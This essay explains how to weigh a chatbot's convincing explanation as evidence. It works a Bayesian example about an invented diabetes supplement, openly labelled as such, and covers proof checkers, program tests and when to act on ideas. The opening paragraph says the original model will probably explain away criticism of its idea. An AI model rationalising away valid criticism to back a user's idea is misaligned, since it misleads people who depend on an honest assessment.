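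*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, recommends that people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help publicly record what their idea predicts and how they will analyse the result, then run the experiment. As a quicker check, it recommends showing the idea to a model that has not seen it before, without saying whose it is, and deciding beforehand how much that model's opinion will count. They should not take the criticism back to the original model, which will probably explain it away.

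One commenter objected, fairly, that much good science, such as building an instrument or simplifying an existing theory, has no experiment or precise hypothesis. But someone who wants to know whether an explanation is true still needs a way to find out if it isn't. A failed prediction can be hard to interpret, since the dose may have been too low or the study too short. A successful prediction may also fit a third explanation that nobody has thought of. Existing data can make testing easier, as long as neither the reader nor the model used those data to build the explanation.

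### A supplement, step by step

Suppose a model clearly explains why a plant extract should prevent type 2 diabetes, and the reader assumes that 5% of such claims are true. The extract is invented, and so are the probabilities in this example, because nobody has measured these rates for supplements.

The reader first looks for an effect and finds a long-term study in which people who took the extract developed diabetes less often than people who did not. Such a study might turn up for 80% of extracts that work. It might also turn up for 40% of those that do not, since people who take supplements tend to look after themselves in other ways. The ratio is 2, which raises the chance that the claim is true to 9.5%.

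The reader next guesses that the model would explain 95% of true claims convincingly but only 10% of false ones. A convincing explanation would then be 9.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, which raises the chance that this claim is true to 50%. To test the guess, the reader asks the model to explain 20 supplement claims that trials have refuted, and it explains 16 of them convincingly. The rate for false claims is therefore about 80%, so the ratio falls to 1.2 and the chance to 11%.

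The reader then learns that the explanation was the best of four drafts. If the drafts were independent, at least one would be convincing for nearly every claim, true or false. The ratio is now 1.0, and the chance goes back to 9.5%. The model also explains convincingly how the extract could cause diabetes, but this doesn't change the chance because the first explanation already provided no evidence.

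The table shows the remaining checks. Each row starts from the chance in the row above, except that the last two rows are alternative results of the same trial.

| What the reader finds | How often, if the claim is true | How often, if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published observations for every step | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 14% |
| A short trial in which the extract lowers blood sugar | 60% | 30% | 2 | 25% |
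| Users have as many accidents as non-users | 80% | 40% | 2 | 40% |
| A large trial finds fewer cases of diabetes | 80% | 2.5% | 32 | 96% |
| Or the large trial finds no benefit | 20% | 97.5% | 0.2 | 12% |

People who take the extract may simply be more careful about their health and safety. The accident figures can test this rival explanation, because more careful people should also have fewer accidents. Researchers got a similar clue from the homicide figures in the hormone study.

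If the reader had kept the original guess about the explanation, the same findings would have raised the chance to 86% instead of 40% before anyone ran a large trial. Many people would start taking the extract if they thought the chance was 86%. The difference comes entirely from assuming that the model rarely explains false claims, and correcting that assumption took 20 questions.

The large trial changes the reader's estimate more than all the other checks combined, but without those checks, a reader who started at 5% would end at 63% after a successful trial, not 96%. The starting estimate matters too. If only 1% of such claims are true, the same findings lead to 11% before the trial and 81% after it succeeds.

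Multiplying the ratios assumes that the checks are independent once we know whether the claim is true, but they often overlap. If the short blood-sugar trial was also the source for one of the steps, the reader has counted that trial twice. Without the separate credit for the steps, the chance that the claim is true, as estimated before the large trial, would fall from 40% to 30%.

### When a computer can check every step

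A mathematical proof written in a formal language needs almost none of this questioning. A program called a proof checker tests whether each line follows from earlier lines and the stated axioms, and rejects the proof if any line does not. The reader can ignore how well the proof reads, who wrote it, and how confident the author sounds.

The number of attempts hardly matters either. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker mistakenly passed one false proof in a million. If a model submitted a thousand attempts at a false theorem, the chance that any would pass would be about 0.1%.

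A valid proof, unlike a physiological explanation such as the caffeine story, also cannot fail because its author left out a fact. If a conclusion follows from some facts, it still follows when someone adds more.

Even so, a proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that the checker may have a bug or the proof may rest on axioms that nobody has proved. People still have to read the theorem's statement, though they can skip the thousands of lines of proof that follow.

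Computer programs are harder to check than proofs but easier to check than explanations in physiology. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a critic could name an input that supposedly made a program give the wrong answer, and running the program on it would settle whether the critic was right. But a program that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tried. An engineer's explanation of a fault can also be tested but not proved. If the fault disappears when the engineer changes the suspected part and returns when the engineer changes it back, that is much better evidence than a clear account of why the part might have failed.

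### An idea to test or a reason to act

A researcher looking for ideas to test doesn't have to believe them first, or spend a week checking each one. Suppose a laboratory can test an idea for £2,000, and a correct one would be worth £100,000. Any idea with more than a 2% chance of being true is worth testing, including the supplement claim, which had a 5% chance before any checks. If a model supplied 20 independent ideas, each with a 5% chance, the probability that at least one was true would be about 64%.

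An explanation that isn't evidence can still help by suggesting what to measure and which step to test first. Kamitani and Shirakawa ask only that people say whether they are offering an explanation as an idea or as evidence, since the same paragraph can serve as either. But the label can get lost. A scientist may write "possible mechanism" in a notebook, a colleague may copy the paragraph into a grant application without it, and a journalist may then report the mechanism as the reason the extract works.

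Deciding what to do requires more, and how much more depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Further checking is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. A healthy person choosing between two cheap, safe teas can pick one without investigating either. A person with diabetes considering replacing a prescribed drug with the extract needs evidence from a trial that compared the two, and should keep taking the drug if there is none.

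Most decisions fall between these, and the quick checks can come first. Asking a neutral question, asking for the opposite and saving the drafts take a few minutes altogether. If the model explains both directions equally well, the reader can drop the explanation and look for studies instead. A hospital or company that makes the same kind of decision every week can justify the test on false claims, because it spreads the work over hundreds of explanations.

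People most often skip the checks when an action seems harmless, but whether it is harmless also needs to be checked. Parkkinen and colleagues report that the advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths.
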